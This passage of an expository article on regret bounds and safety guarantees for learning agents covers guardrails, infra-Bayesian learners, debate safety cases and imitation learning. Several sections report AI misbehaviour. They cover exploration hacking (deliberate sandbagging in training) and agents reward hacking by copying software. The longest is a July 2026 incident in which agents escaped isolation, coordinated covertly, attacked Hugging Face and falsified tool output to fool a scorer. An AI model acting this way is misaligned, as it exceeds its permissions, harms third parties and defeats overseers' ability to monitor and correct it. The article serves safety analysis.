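The theorem offers no guarantee in most of that middle range. Each list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires α below 0.00005, and the theorem guarantees nothing when α is above 0.001. In practice, the guardrail's estimates were at or above the true risk much more often than the theorem required. But for large α, this was mainly because the guardrail overestimated the risk of fairly safe actions. For actions with a 50% chance of an explosion, it usually underestimated the risk.

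The experiment therefore supports the theorem but doesn't yet show that the guardrail is useful, because the version with a guarantee blocked nearly everything. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem. They also don't yet know how to search for the worst plausible hypothesis quickly enough, or how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the guardrail's estimates.

### From ideal agents to neural networks

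With 1,024 hypotheses, a computer can calculate every probability exactly. A large neural network could at best approximate these calculations. LawZero, a Montreal organization with Bengio as scientific director, is working on such an approximation. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail for existing commercial models.

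The core of LawZero's design is a network that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the network assigns a probability of 0.05 to rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety argument for this predictor. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset that distinguishes "someone claimed X" from "X is true", and training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. A guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too far.

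The main theorem in this argument bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that underestimates harm across many questions in a coordinated way. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. If the share were one in a billion and the factor a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small but don't measure them for a real network. They also haven't completed an algorithm for preparing the data.

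Unlike the earlier harm bound, this guarantee measures danger by what an ideal Bayesian would predict from the data, so it doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal. The guardrail also compares a single prediction with its threshold, with safety margins for error, instead of searching for the worst plausible hypothesis. In the database example, that prediction would be close to the average of 0.87%, and the command would go through unless the margin were large enough.

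Ebtekar and Cohen also see a possible way to apply their approach to neural networks. They cite research suggesting that large networks work well because they roughly approximate the ideal Bayesian predictor, and point to a 2025 method for training a pessimistic reward model. But their safety proof depends on hypotheses that fit all past data and predict disaster after some new event. Nothing in ordinary training makes a network assign these hypotheses the right probability, because they predict the training data no better than hypotheses without the disaster. A developer could train several networks and act on the most pessimistic one, but all of them might fail to predict the same danger.

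## Regret bounds when no hypothesis matches the world

The regret bounds for the delegative learner and for cautious Bayesian agents require the true environment to be among the agent's hypotheses. An agent that is much smaller than its environment can't meet this requirement. But it can learn hypotheses that describe only part of the world, and some regret bounds apply to such learners.

### Why realizability fails

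A learner can only use hypotheses it has the computing power to work with. Appel and Kosoy point out that an exact description of the physical world would need an astronomical number of states. It would also have to include the computer that runs the agent.

Other agents make the problem worse. Suppose Alice wants to predict Bob's yes-or-no choices and starts with a thousand hypotheses about him. If one of them were true, she could follow the majority of the surviving hypotheses and make at most nine mistakes. But suppose Bob runs a copy of Alice's program and always does the opposite of what it predicts. Alice is then wrong every time, so after ten rounds she has no hypothesis left. If she adds a hypothesis about this trick, her program changes, and Bob can copy the new version. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a natural class of strategies that includes the strategies of agents who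 use that class as their hypotheses. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes this problem as still open.

Theorists usually respond by assuming nothing about the world and comparing the learner with the best policy in a fixed class, as the exponential-weights theorem does. This works well if the learner finds out what every policy would have lost. Kosoy and Pathak note that if it sees only the result of its own action, regret grows with the square root of the number of policies. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, regret over a million rounds is about 32,000 with a thousand policies. With a million policies it is a million, the most the learner could lose. In reinforcement learning, such guarantees usually require an infeasible amount of data.

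Another approach adds a term to the regret bound that measures the distance between the world and the nearest hypothesis. This term grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the bound no longer guarantees sublinear regret. Appel and Kosoy add that the nearest hypothesis typically has to be a good approximation in every state, while realistic models are often accurate only within a limited range.

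### Guessing paired bits

A Bayesian learner is *misspecified* if none of its hypotheses is true. If the data come from a stationary source, it typically settles on the hypothesis whose predictions are closest to the truth, which may be good enough. If an opponent chooses the data, it can do worse than random guessing and still become more confident.

Suppose bits arrive in pairs, and the second bit of each pair always copies the first. A learner guesses each bit before it appears. It assumes that the bits are independent, like tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, and its prior slightly favors 1, as if it had already seen two 1s and one 0. It therefore guesses whichever bit has been more common, and repeats its last guess if the counts are level.

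An opponent who controls the first bit of each pair can defeat this learner with the repeating sequence 0, 0, 1, 1. The learner guesses 1 and the bit is 0, which brings the counts level. It guesses 1 again, and the bit is 0 again. Now 0 is ahead, so the learner guesses 0, but the opponent switches to 1. The learner is wrong every time, while its confidence that the coin is fair grows and its estimate of the bias approaches 50%. If it broke ties at random, it would still be wrong 75% of the time.

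A learner might have the hypothesis that the second bit copies the first, and assume nothing about the first bit. The opponent may make it miss every first bit, but it gets every second bit right, so it is right at least half the time.

### Regret against a guaranteed value

An *imprecise hypothesis* fixes some facts about the world and leaves the rest open. For each action, it gives a set of probability distributions over outcomes instead of a single one. For a pair of bits, the hypothesis that one copies the other allows every distribution in which 01 and 10 have probability zero. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism*, a general theory of learning and deciding with such sets.

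The guaranteed value of an action is its lowest expected reward over all the distributions in its set. Let V be the highest guaranteed value of any action under the true hypothesis. Regret over T rounds is then

T × V − expected total reward.

In every round, an opponent may pick any distribution that the true hypothesis allows, and can base the choice on everything that has happened so far.

With one point per correct guess and one pair per round, V is 1 for the copying hypothesis. Suppose the learner also considers the hypothesis that the second bit is always the opposite of the first. It might guess both bits of the first pair wrong, but that pair shows which hypothesis is true. Over 1,000 pairs it earns at least 999 of the guaranteed 1,000 points, so its regret is at most 1.

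A learner with low regret can do better than the worst case when the world is favorable. Appel and Kosoy point out that several hypotheses can be true at once, and that such a learner does at least about as well as the best guarantee any of the true hypotheses gives. If all the bits are 1 and the learner's hypotheses include "every bit is 1", it earns nearly two points per pair.

This approach weakens realizability but doesn't remove it, because some hypothesis still has to be true. If the second bit fails to match the first in one pair out of a hundred, the hypothesis that it always copies the first is false, and the bound no longer applies.

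### The bounds so far

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studies a learner that repeatedly picks one of many options and sees only that option's outcome. One of her examples is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights every day. The average number of leisure trips is constant, but the split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and even the lights. A hypothesis specifies the average total but not the split. The learner's results approach what the best fixed timing guarantees under the worst possible split.

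The regret bound in this setting grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors, even with infinitely many options. It also grows with the square of the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses. Kosoy's analysis does not account for computing time.

The theorem requires hypotheses to be equations, such as "the total averages 5,000 trips". Inequalities can be much harder to learn. Kosoy constructs hypotheses that come arbitrarily close to simple inequalities and proves that, in the limit, every learner's average regret grows at least like T^((D−3)/(D−1)), where D is the number of dimensions. With D = 101 and a million rounds, her formula gives a regret of at least 148,000 when rewards range from −1 to 1. This matters because many safety facts are inequalities, such as "this procedure fails at most 1% of the time".

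Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to reinforcement learning, where inequalities are allowed if the number of states is finite. For T episodes with H steps each, S states and A actions, their bound is roughly

H × √(S³ × A × T).

With 10 steps, 100 states and 10 actions, the bound is about 31,600 × √T. If the guaranteed reward per episode is at most 1, the bound is vacuous for the first billion episodes. Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve a √T rate. The learner must be compared with a guaranteed value because, according to a proof they cite, regret against the best policy in hindsight can grow exponentially with the horizon.

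*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) considers prediction without actions. One example is a car whose driver is unpredictable but whose movements obey the laws of physics. The learner predicts a set of possible outcomes. It makes a mistake if the set leaves out the actual outcome or includes one that the true hypothesis rules out. Depending on the hypothesis class, the best possible number of mistakes over T rounds is constant, about √T or proportional to T. These bounds don't limit computing time.

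Hypotheses that leave some facts open can make learning much slower. Suppose one of a thousand inputs always has the label 1, while the others can have either 0 or 1. Each of a thousand hypotheses names a different input as the one that is always 1. If an input has only ever had the label 1, the learner can't tell whether a 0 is possible there. An opponent can force 999 mistakes over a million rounds, compared with nine for a thousand ordinary hypotheses that specify every label.

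Steven Byrnes also worried that infra-Bayesian methods might need too much computing power. Kosoy and Pathak partly addressed this concern in October 2026 with a polynomial-time learner whose regret grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors. It works when options and outcomes are points in a ball and rewards and facts are linear.

The learner summarizes the outcomes it has seen as an ellipsoid. It picks the option with the best worst case, giving little weight to outcomes far outside the ellipsoid. It repeats this option until the average outcome is clearly outside, then enlarges the ellipsoid and picks again. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of enlargements grows only like ln T. The learner loses about √T in reward for each enlargement, plus about 1/√T per round, which adds up to another √T over T rounds.

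Small changes to the setting make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it unless P = NP. One such change is to make the outcome an item from a finite list instead of a point in a ball. Computing the best option is then hard even for a learner that already knows the true hypothesis. Many decisions have a finite list of possible outcomes, so the efficient algorithm covers only a narrow set of problems.

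### The dispute over what the theory is for

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy defends this research by arguing that proving a design safe within a mathematical model reduces the problem to checking the model's assumptions. She compares this to computer security, where a provably secure protocol doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password. She also argues that, without a theory, experiments give little confidence about new domains, scales and algorithms.

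Neural networks contain no list of hypotheses, but Kosoy claims in her replies to Byrnes that the regret of any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must vanish in the long run under some natural prior. She thinks deep reinforcement learning also satisfies such bounds, although nobody can yet describe the prior or the rate. As a starting point, she cites a proof that three-layer networks can learn any function that a similar network with sufficiently smooth components can express. In an interview with Will Petillo, she said results of this kind cover only very simple cases.

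Her claim depends heavily on the word "natural". For any algorithm, one can choose a prior that favors the environments where it does well, so the claim is testable only if somebody names the prior in advance. A prior would strongly support her claim if it correctly predicted how much experience networks need on tasks that weren't used to choose it. If networks kept failing on tasks that every plausible prior treats as simple, that would be evidence against her claim. Qiu and colleagues found that larger language models need shorter codes to reach the same loss, which mildly supports her claim, but their finding is about predicting text, not choosing actions.

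Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, doesn't expect to apply these algorithms directly to alignment, partly because they need an adequate reward function. In his view, getting one would require people to keep up with what the AI knows, and a method for that would also solve other parts of the problem. He also considers exact imitation of humans impractical. He still values the research because its well-posed problems contain some of the real difficulties, and solving them may teach something useful. He rates it somewhat below work he considers more directly applicable.

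The two views are compatible, because deep learning could satisfy a regret bound, as Kosoy expects, while the reward in that bound fails to capture what people want. A working system with an informative bound, measured in a reward its developers had good reason to trust, would count against Christiano's doubts. If the theorems keep improving but nobody can supply such a reward, that would support them. The mathematics may not be the main obstacle for long. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a rate of T^(2/3), and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra used their notes to improve it to √T.

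### Which facts the hypotheses include

A guaranteed minimum protects people only if the hypotheses include the facts that matter for safety. Suppose an assistant can clean up a server with a fast command that earns 0.9 or a slow one that earns 0.6, and either earns 0 if it destroys data. If the assistant's hypotheses describe only the speed of the commands, they don't rule out that either command destroys data, so the guaranteed value of both is 0. An assistant that destroys data every day therefore has no regret.

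If the true hypothesis also includes the claim that the slow command never destroys data, the guaranteed value rises to 0.6, and the assistant must earn nearly that much on average. But with a regret of 1,000 over a million rounds, it could still destroy data about 1,670 times with the fast command while using the slow one almost all the time.

The guarantee fails in a different way when the world contains traps. In Kosoy's earlier example with two worlds, one action leads to a state where every later reward is 0. In the setting with repeated choices, a hypothesis must allow for every outcome that could follow an action in any round, including rounds after the learner has entered the trap. The guaranteed value is therefore 0, and a learner that enters the trap in round one has no regret. The reinforcement learning version can represent a trap within an episode, but it has the same problem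 if the damage carries over to later episodes.

The learners for repeated choices also take risks that the pessimistic Bayesian agents avoid. They assume the worst about whatever a hypothesis doesn't specify, but they choose between hypotheses optimistically. If an untested option has a high guaranteed value under one plausible hypothesis, they try it, and they learn only from the result whether the hypothesis was wrong.

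## Safety arguments that rely on retraining during deployment

A developer who doesn't know the right hypotheses can instead keep training an ordinary neural network on the decisions it faces in use. When the network gets a new kind of input wrong, the error becomes training data. In a low-stakes setting, this could keep the total harm small without guaranteeing that any single decision is safe. Paul Christiano made this argument in 2021, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a detailed case for the safety of an AI research agent.

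### The low-stakes bound

Suppose no single decision can do more than ρ units of harm, and retraining takes each decision into account after a delay of k further decisions. Over T decisions, Christiano aims for a total regret, compared with an equally capable system that does what people want, of at most about

ρ × k × √T.

With a delay of k = 1,000, this bound is vacuous for the first million decisions, since the system can't lose more than ρ × T anyway. It guarantees an average loss below 1% of ρ only after about 10 billion decisions. A chatbot with a billion requests a day gets there in ten days, but a research agent that takes 10,000 actions a day needs about 2,700 years. The required number of decisions grows with the square of the delay, so faster retraining helps a lot. With k = 10, a million decisions are enough, which takes the research agent 100 days.

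The developer could instead shorten these times, in theory, by running k copies of the learner in turn, so that each copy gets feedback on its last decision before it makes the next. Each copy makes T/k decisions and has a regret of about ρ√(T/k), so the total regret is about ρ√(kT). For k = 1,000, the average regret per decision then falls below 1% of ρ after 10 million decisions.

Like Kosoy's regret bound, Christiano's counts everything the system loses in a trap. For each decision, he measures how much value is lost even if the system behaves perfectly afterwards. These losses add up to the whole difference in value between the actual run and a perfect one, because each decision starts from the situation the previous one left. An ordinary round-by-round regret bound on these losses therefore bounds that whole difference.

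The limit ρ now includes the danger from traps. If one decision can destroy everything of value, ρ equals all of that value, and after 10 billion decisions the bound would allow 100 million such losses. The limit must also hold in every state the system reaches, including those created by its own mistakes. Reading a stolen password does little harm in itself, but it increases the harm that the next command can do.

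The argument also assumes a training signal that measures each cost correctly. Christiano made this assumption on purpose, to separate the problem of finding a good objective from that of preventing rare disasters.

### From convex losses to neural networks

The √T in the bound comes from theorems about stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. The proofs require a *convex* loss, roughly one shaped like a bowl, so that going downhill leads to the lowest point. A neural network's loss can have many separate valleys, and training may end in a poor one.

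Christiano conceded that theorists can't prove much of interest here for neural networks. He defended his argument with a bound that compares the system with the best model training can find, rather than the best possible model. Poor training should limit aligned and unaligned models alike. Any good alignment method also has to come with an explanation of why an aligned model isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one. He added that the experiments he knew of were consistent with such a bound, and that contrary evidence would change his mind.

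This is plausible as a prediction about average performance, but it makes safety depend on the reference used to measure regret. If every model that training can find cheats whenever cheating is advantageous, a system that cheats may have no regret. The safety argument therefore also requires showing that training can find an aligned model.

### When the best policy changes

The theorem can still apply when new kinds of input appear, because a policy specifies what to do in every situation. Christiano's argument requires one learnable model that would do well on the whole sequence of inputs. The system may do badly for a while after each shift, but the bound limits the total loss from these periods.

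A fixed reference isn't enough when the right response to the same input changes. For example, a command that used to be harmless may now delete the only copy of a file. Christiano's reference also changes, because it is the aligned counterpart of a model that keeps getting more capable. He expected similar methods to work with a changing reference.

Exponential weights adapts slowly to such changes. Suppose one policy makes no mistakes for 10,000 rounds while another is always wrong, and then they swap. With the learning speed from the earlier example (η = 0.0074), the second policy's weight at the swap is about 10^32 times smaller than the first's. The learner will mostly follow the first policy, which is now always wrong, for nearly 10,000 more rounds. A variant called Fixed Share avoids this by moving a small part of every policy's weight to the others after each round, so that no weight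 gets too close to zero.

The bound then grows with the number of changes. Suppose the run has m equally long phases, each with its own best policy, and the learner starts afresh at each change. Its regret is at most m times the bound for T/m rounds, which comes to

√(m × T × ln N / 2).

With a thousand policies and a million rounds, the bound is about 1,860 for one phase, 18,600 for 100 phases and 186,000 for 10,000 phases. If the learner doesn't know when the changes happen, the bound gets worse by a logarithmic factor. *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees* proves that growth on the order of √m is unavoidable in a related setting, where new policies keep becoming available and the learner sees only some of its own losses.

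Regret against a changing reference is therefore sublinear only if changes become rarer over time. If the best policy keeps changing every 100 rounds, the bound on average regret per round stays at about 19%, however long the run.

A good record doesn't rule out a bad period after the next change. If the regret bound for a run is 1,860 and the system's regret so far is 860, the system could still fail 1,000 times in a row without exceeding the bound.

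### The debate safety case

A *safety case* is a developer's argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Buhl and colleagues at AISI sketch one for an agent that does AI research inside an AI company. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it run for about 12 hours, take out a written report and reset the data centre. The sketch focuses on the risk that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by reporting false results.

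People may be unable to judge the work of such an agent directly, so its reward comes from *debate*. One copy of the model defends an answer by splitting it into smaller claims, and another copy looks for the weak ones. A human, or a model that imitates human judgement, then decides about one small claim, and training rewards the winner. The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better with a different strategy.
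2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. A system with this error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The third claim relies on Christiano's argument. The developer also holds debates about the agent's actions during deployment and retrains it every k steps. If the agent behaved well in training only to avoid correction, it would face the same correction in use. But training with debate still leaves some errors, so the regret bound in the sketch is, apart from constants,

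ρ × k × √T + ρ × ε′ × T.

The second term grows in proportion to T, so the bound isn't sublinear. With k = 1,000 and ε′ = 0.1%, the two terms are equal at a trillion decisions, and the bound on the average loss never falls below 0.1% of ρ.

Safety therefore depends heavily on the fourth claim. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as it could be, and argue that successful sabotage takes at least Z bad actions in a single run. Suppose Z is 50 and a run has 10,000 actions with an average error rate of 0.1%, or ten errors per run. If errors are independent, the chance of 50 or more in one run is about 2 in 10^19. If they cluster, the same average allows 50 errors in every fifth run. Without assuming independence, the average error rate would have to be below five in a billion to guarantee that the chance of sabotage is below one in a million per run.

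Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their argument works only if each run is isolated and can't coordinate with other runs. They also note that the agent might interfere with the reset.

Harm can build up even if every answer is correct. When a task has many correct solutions, a misaligned system could keep choosing those that cause harm later, such as working code that makes a future attack easier. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* calls this the "exploitable search problem". If the loss measures only correctness, these choices add no regret, so a regret bound does not limit the harm.

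### Exploration guarantees

Buhl and colleagues say that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. Human judges may make systematic mistakes that debaters learn to exploit, and ordinary training may not reach the equilibrium in a realistic time. They call the need for *exploration guarantees* "a major gap". Such a guarantee would be evidence that the model hasn't missed high rewards by leaving some strategies untried.

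Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries. In *exploration hacking*, a model deliberately avoids some highly rewarded behaviour during training so that training won't reinforce it.

In a debate, for example, a model might know the argument that exposes a false claim and choose not to make it. If it makes that argument in one debate in a million, there is a 1% chance that the argument will appear at least once in 10,000 training debates. Exponential weights doesn't have this problem, because it also learns from the losses of policies it didn't follow.

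AISI suggests a test in which one debater is trained further while the other stays fixed. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably already playing close to its best. The test is weaker if the opponent is a copy of the same model and avoids the same arguments.

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) ran the first experiments on the problem, training models to underperform on selected tasks in biosecurity or AI research. Further reinforcement learning failed to bring out the hidden abilities, although the models still did well on related tasks. Monitors could detect these models, and training them on ordinary worked examples quickly restored their performance. Leading models that were not trained to underperform sometimes reasoned about suppressing their exploration when they had enough information about their training.

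These results show that exploration hacking is possible and that simple forms of it are detectable. They don't show how often it arises on its own, because researchers taught the models that resisted to do so. A guarantee would also have to cover strategies that a monitor doesn't recognize.

Researchers have made more progress on the second claim. The safety case was written with the debate rules from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) in mind. These rules give correct answers only on average over many questions, and the second debater's winning strategy can depend on what the first one does. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with rules that work for each question separately and make honesty the best strategy whatever the opponent does.

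In the main example, a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it. Suppose the claim is false, but a dishonest debater says that 66 of the papers support it. At least 17 of those 66 don't, so an opponent who checks one at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding a false statement. If the debater names only 50 papers, a single false statement is enough to change the result, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. The new rules let the opponent win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to single errors.

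With five levels of claims like the first one, each debate has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the lie. About 4,700 debates therefore give 99% confidence of exposing it, while a complete check would involve nearly 10 billion claims. Li and colleagues also prove that no rules can do substantially better if they use human judgement only as a source of yes-or-no answers. But their theorem covers only questions with arguments that are robust to small errors. It also identifies the winning strategy without showing that training will find it, and guarantees about exploration are still missing.

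### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the kind of isolation that the safety case requires. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than in its public products. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test would score them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems.

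The incident shows how wrong a developer can be about ρ, k and the independence of errors, though it didn't directly test the debate safety case. OpenAI wasn't holding debates about the agents' actions or retraining the agents as they worked. The agents' closed environments also had access to a shared internal service that could reach the internet, whereas the safety case calls for an offline data centre.

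The delay was 68 days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May, during training, and the security alert that led OpenAI to uncover the attack came on 19 July. An internal team had seen some of the activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant it was. If each message or file counts as one decision, the delay k was above 70,000. With a delay that long, Christiano's bound guarantees an average loss below 1% of ρ only after about 50 trillion decisions.

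The harm one action could do grew during those weeks. In May an agent left a note asking for a missing file. By 12 July, agents had login details for Hugging Face's databases and cloud services, and a week later they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An estimate of ρ from May would have been far too low in July.

The agents' errors were also far from independent. METR looked at 533 agents that were on the message board before the attack and found that over 90% quickly joined in. Agents joined even though they recognized the attack was outside their task, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. OpenAI also quotes agents that called the activity unethical and refused to take part. Tests of agents that were really isolated could not have measured how strongly the agents would influence each other.

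After the outage, OpenAI cleared the message board and closed the flaw the agents had used. It believed this had solved the problem, but two days later the agents built a new board in a different way, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

Earlier training had made the behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that attempts to get around the limits of the environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training reinforced them. In one case, an agent copied the software it was supposed to recreate and received a high reward. This is a serious problem for any argument that relies on retraining, because retraining corrects only behaviour that receives low reward.

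Debates about an agent's actions also require an accurate record of those actions. METR found that agents had falsified the output of their tools in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. These falsifications were small tests, and the agents said they were trying to trick the automated scorer, not people.

Better safeguards might have prevented much of the harm. OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's reasoning, weren't running during these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In a later test, the instructions and controls from OpenAI's public chatbot made attacks on infrastructure rarer, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more.

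OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity that triggered a most-severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A pause limits losses much as fast retraining does, since paused agents can't act. If a 30-minute delay replaced a 68-day one, k would fall by a factor of about 3,000, and the number of decisions Christiano's bound requires would fall by a factor of about ten million. These reductions apply only to behaviour that the monitors detect, and recent models have become harder to monitor.

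### What a computer-checked proof leaves open

No proof, even a computer-checked one, can establish such facts about a deployed system. The Lean-verified regret bounds from October 2026 concern agents that learn by writing reusable instructions for themselves while their weights stay fixed. The main theorem adds up several sources of loss, including the chance that the agent never writes a useful instruction. If each attempt succeeds with probability at least p, this chance is at most (1 − p)^n after n attempts, or about 0.5% for p = 10% and n = 50. In an example constructed in the paper, the regret over about a million tasks is at most about 3,700, compared with about a million for an agent that never revises itself.

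Lean can't determine p for a real agent. If p is zero, the agent may never write a useful instruction, and the theorem doesn't guarantee sublinear regret.

The deployed agent also has to behave almost exactly like the one in the mathematical model. If the probabilities differ by at most e at each step, the total loss over T tasks can change by as much as T² × e, unless the effects of each deviation are limited. To keep the change below 1% per task over a million tasks, e has to be below one in 100 million. Even if every deviation were easy to recognize, confirming that e is this small with 95% confidence would take about 300 million independent steps without a deviation.

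The paper also assumes that the agent performs only legal operations and runs only programs from a register. In July, OpenAI's agents used a message board that nobody had authorized and made some of their tools return false results. A theorem about agents that perform only legal operations wouldn't have applied to them, even though the theorem would still have been true.

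## Training methods that came out of regret analysis

A theorem that doesn't cover a deployed system may still have influenced how developers trained it. Regret analysis has influenced training in at least two ways. One line of work led to training language models on a teacher's corrections of text the models wrote. Another led to the *optimizers* (rules for adjusting a network's weights) that developers use for most large models.

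### Compounding errors

The simplest way to imitate a mentor is to record the mentor's decisions and train a policy to predict them. Suppose the policy gets 1% of the recorded decisions wrong on average (ε = 0.01). It then acts alone for T = 100 steps, and each bad step adds 1 to its loss. Its first mistake may take it to a state the mentor never visited, for which it has no training examples. In the worst case, every later step is bad too.

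The chance that the policy leaves the mentor's path is at most εT, and leaving it can add up to T to the loss. The expected loss is therefore at most εT². Here that bound is 100, which is also the most the policy could lose. If the policy is equally likely to slip at every step, the expected loss is 37.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a similar example from sequence prediction. A program predicts each item from the one before it and is wrong 1% of the time when the previous item is correct. When it has to predict from its own outputs, the paper's formula gives about 29 mistakes in a sequence of 100 items. Language models face the same problem because they learn to continue text written by people and then have to continue their own.

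### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation), which also trains on the states the learner reaches. In the first round, the mentor acts and a policy learns from the recording. In each later round, the current policy acts, the mentor gives the right action for every state the policy reached, and a new policy learns from all the data so far.

Suppose the final policy disagrees with the mentor in a share ε of the states that it reaches itself. Let u be the most that one wrong action can cost if the mentor takes over right afterwards. Now compare a run in which the mentor takes every step with one in which the policy takes the first step, then with one in which it takes the first two, and so on. Each additional step by the policy adds at most u times its chance of a wrong action there. Over the whole run, the expected loss is at most

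u × ε × T.

If the mentor can recover from any mistake at a cost of 1, this is 1 instead of 100.

Each round of DAgger counts as one round of online learning, and a policy's loss is how often it disagrees with the mentor in the states it reaches. These states change with the policy, but regret bounds hold for any sequence of losses. The policies therefore do almost as well on average as the best single policy in hindsight. At least one of them does no worse than this average, and the developer can deploy that one with fixed weights.

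The proof requires strongly convex losses, which neural networks don't have, and some policy in the class must imitate the mentor well in all these states. Traps are a more serious limitation, because if the mentor can't undo a mistake, u may be as large as T, and the bound is εT² again. The learner also has to reach bad states during training, which is harmless in the racing and Super Mario games that Ross and colleagues used but not in a real car.

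### Language models that learn from their own drafts

In *on-policy distillation*, a language model can make its mistakes in drafts that nobody uses. The model, called the student, writes an answer, and a stronger model, the teacher, calculates the probability it would have given each token. The student's reward for a token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. Maximizing this reward minimizes the student's KL divergence from the teacher, whereas training with a reward model uses KL divergence only as a penalty.

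*On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, names DAgger as an inspiration. In one of its examples, the student treated a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because that answer followed from what came before.

The post also cites results reported by Qwen3's developers. A model from this open family scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after training on fixed teacher text. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. In its own experiment, Thinking Machines Lab used on-policy distillation to raise a model's score from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. It estimates that further training on fixed teacher text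 would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute, but this comparison relies on extrapolating a trend. Large developers have since adopted the method. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that NVIDIA used it to train Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten specialized teachers.

### How large the gap is

Newer results suggest that fixed demonstrations may not be so much worse. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the loss from training on them can also grow only in proportion to T. Their analysis counts whole runs instead of single steps. Suppose the mentor never acts at random and follows one of a thousand candidate policies. By the calculation for realizable classes in the first section, 1,152 complete demonstrations are enough to conclude with 99% confidence that any candidate matching all of them departs from the mentor in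 at most 1% of runs. Even if a run with a departure incurs a loss of 1 on each of its 100 steps, the expected loss per run is at most 1, the same as DAgger's bound.

The older bound is still correct, since a policy that is wrong in 1% of steps may depart from the mentor in every run. But enough demonstrations will rule out such a policy. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, questioning the mentor during training can't improve on training on fixed demonstrations with the usual language-model loss.

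This result assumes that the learner only has to do as well as the mentor it observes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a mentor who makes random mistakes and a learner who should do as well as the mentor would without them. If the mentor errs in 20% of steps, only about one 100-step demonstration in five billion is free of errors. Demonstrations therefore almost never show the later states of a flawless run, and the number required grows exponentially with the number of steps, T. A learner that acts for itself can reach those states and ask the mentor what to do there, so the number of runs it needs grows only as T². In two arithmetic tasks with an artificially noisy teacher, the researchers' version of on-policy distillation clearly outperformed both training on fixed demonstrations and standard on-policy distillation.

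DAgger also assumes that the mentor can give the right action in every state the learner reaches, but a teacher model's advice can get worse when it reads text it would never have written. In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) therefore tried having the student write all its drafts once, before training, instead of writing fresh ones during training. The old drafts gave better results for 14 of 17 pairs of student and teacher. In one case, the student's average score on competition mathematics was 39.8% with old drafts and 26.2% with fresh ones. Fresh drafts were slightly better only for some pairs whose predictions were already similar.

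In two pairs, drafts from the untrained student also worked better than text from the teacher. The evidence therefore supports DAgger's main idea, that a learner should train on the states it reaches itself, more than it supports collecting new states in every round.

### AdaGrad, Adam and a false proof

Regret analysis also says how far an optimizer should move each weight. Suppose the losses are convex and a weight starts at a distance D from its best value. In each round, gradient descent changes the weight by γ times the slope g of the loss. The regret is then at most

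D² / (2γ) + (γ / 2) × (sum of all g²).

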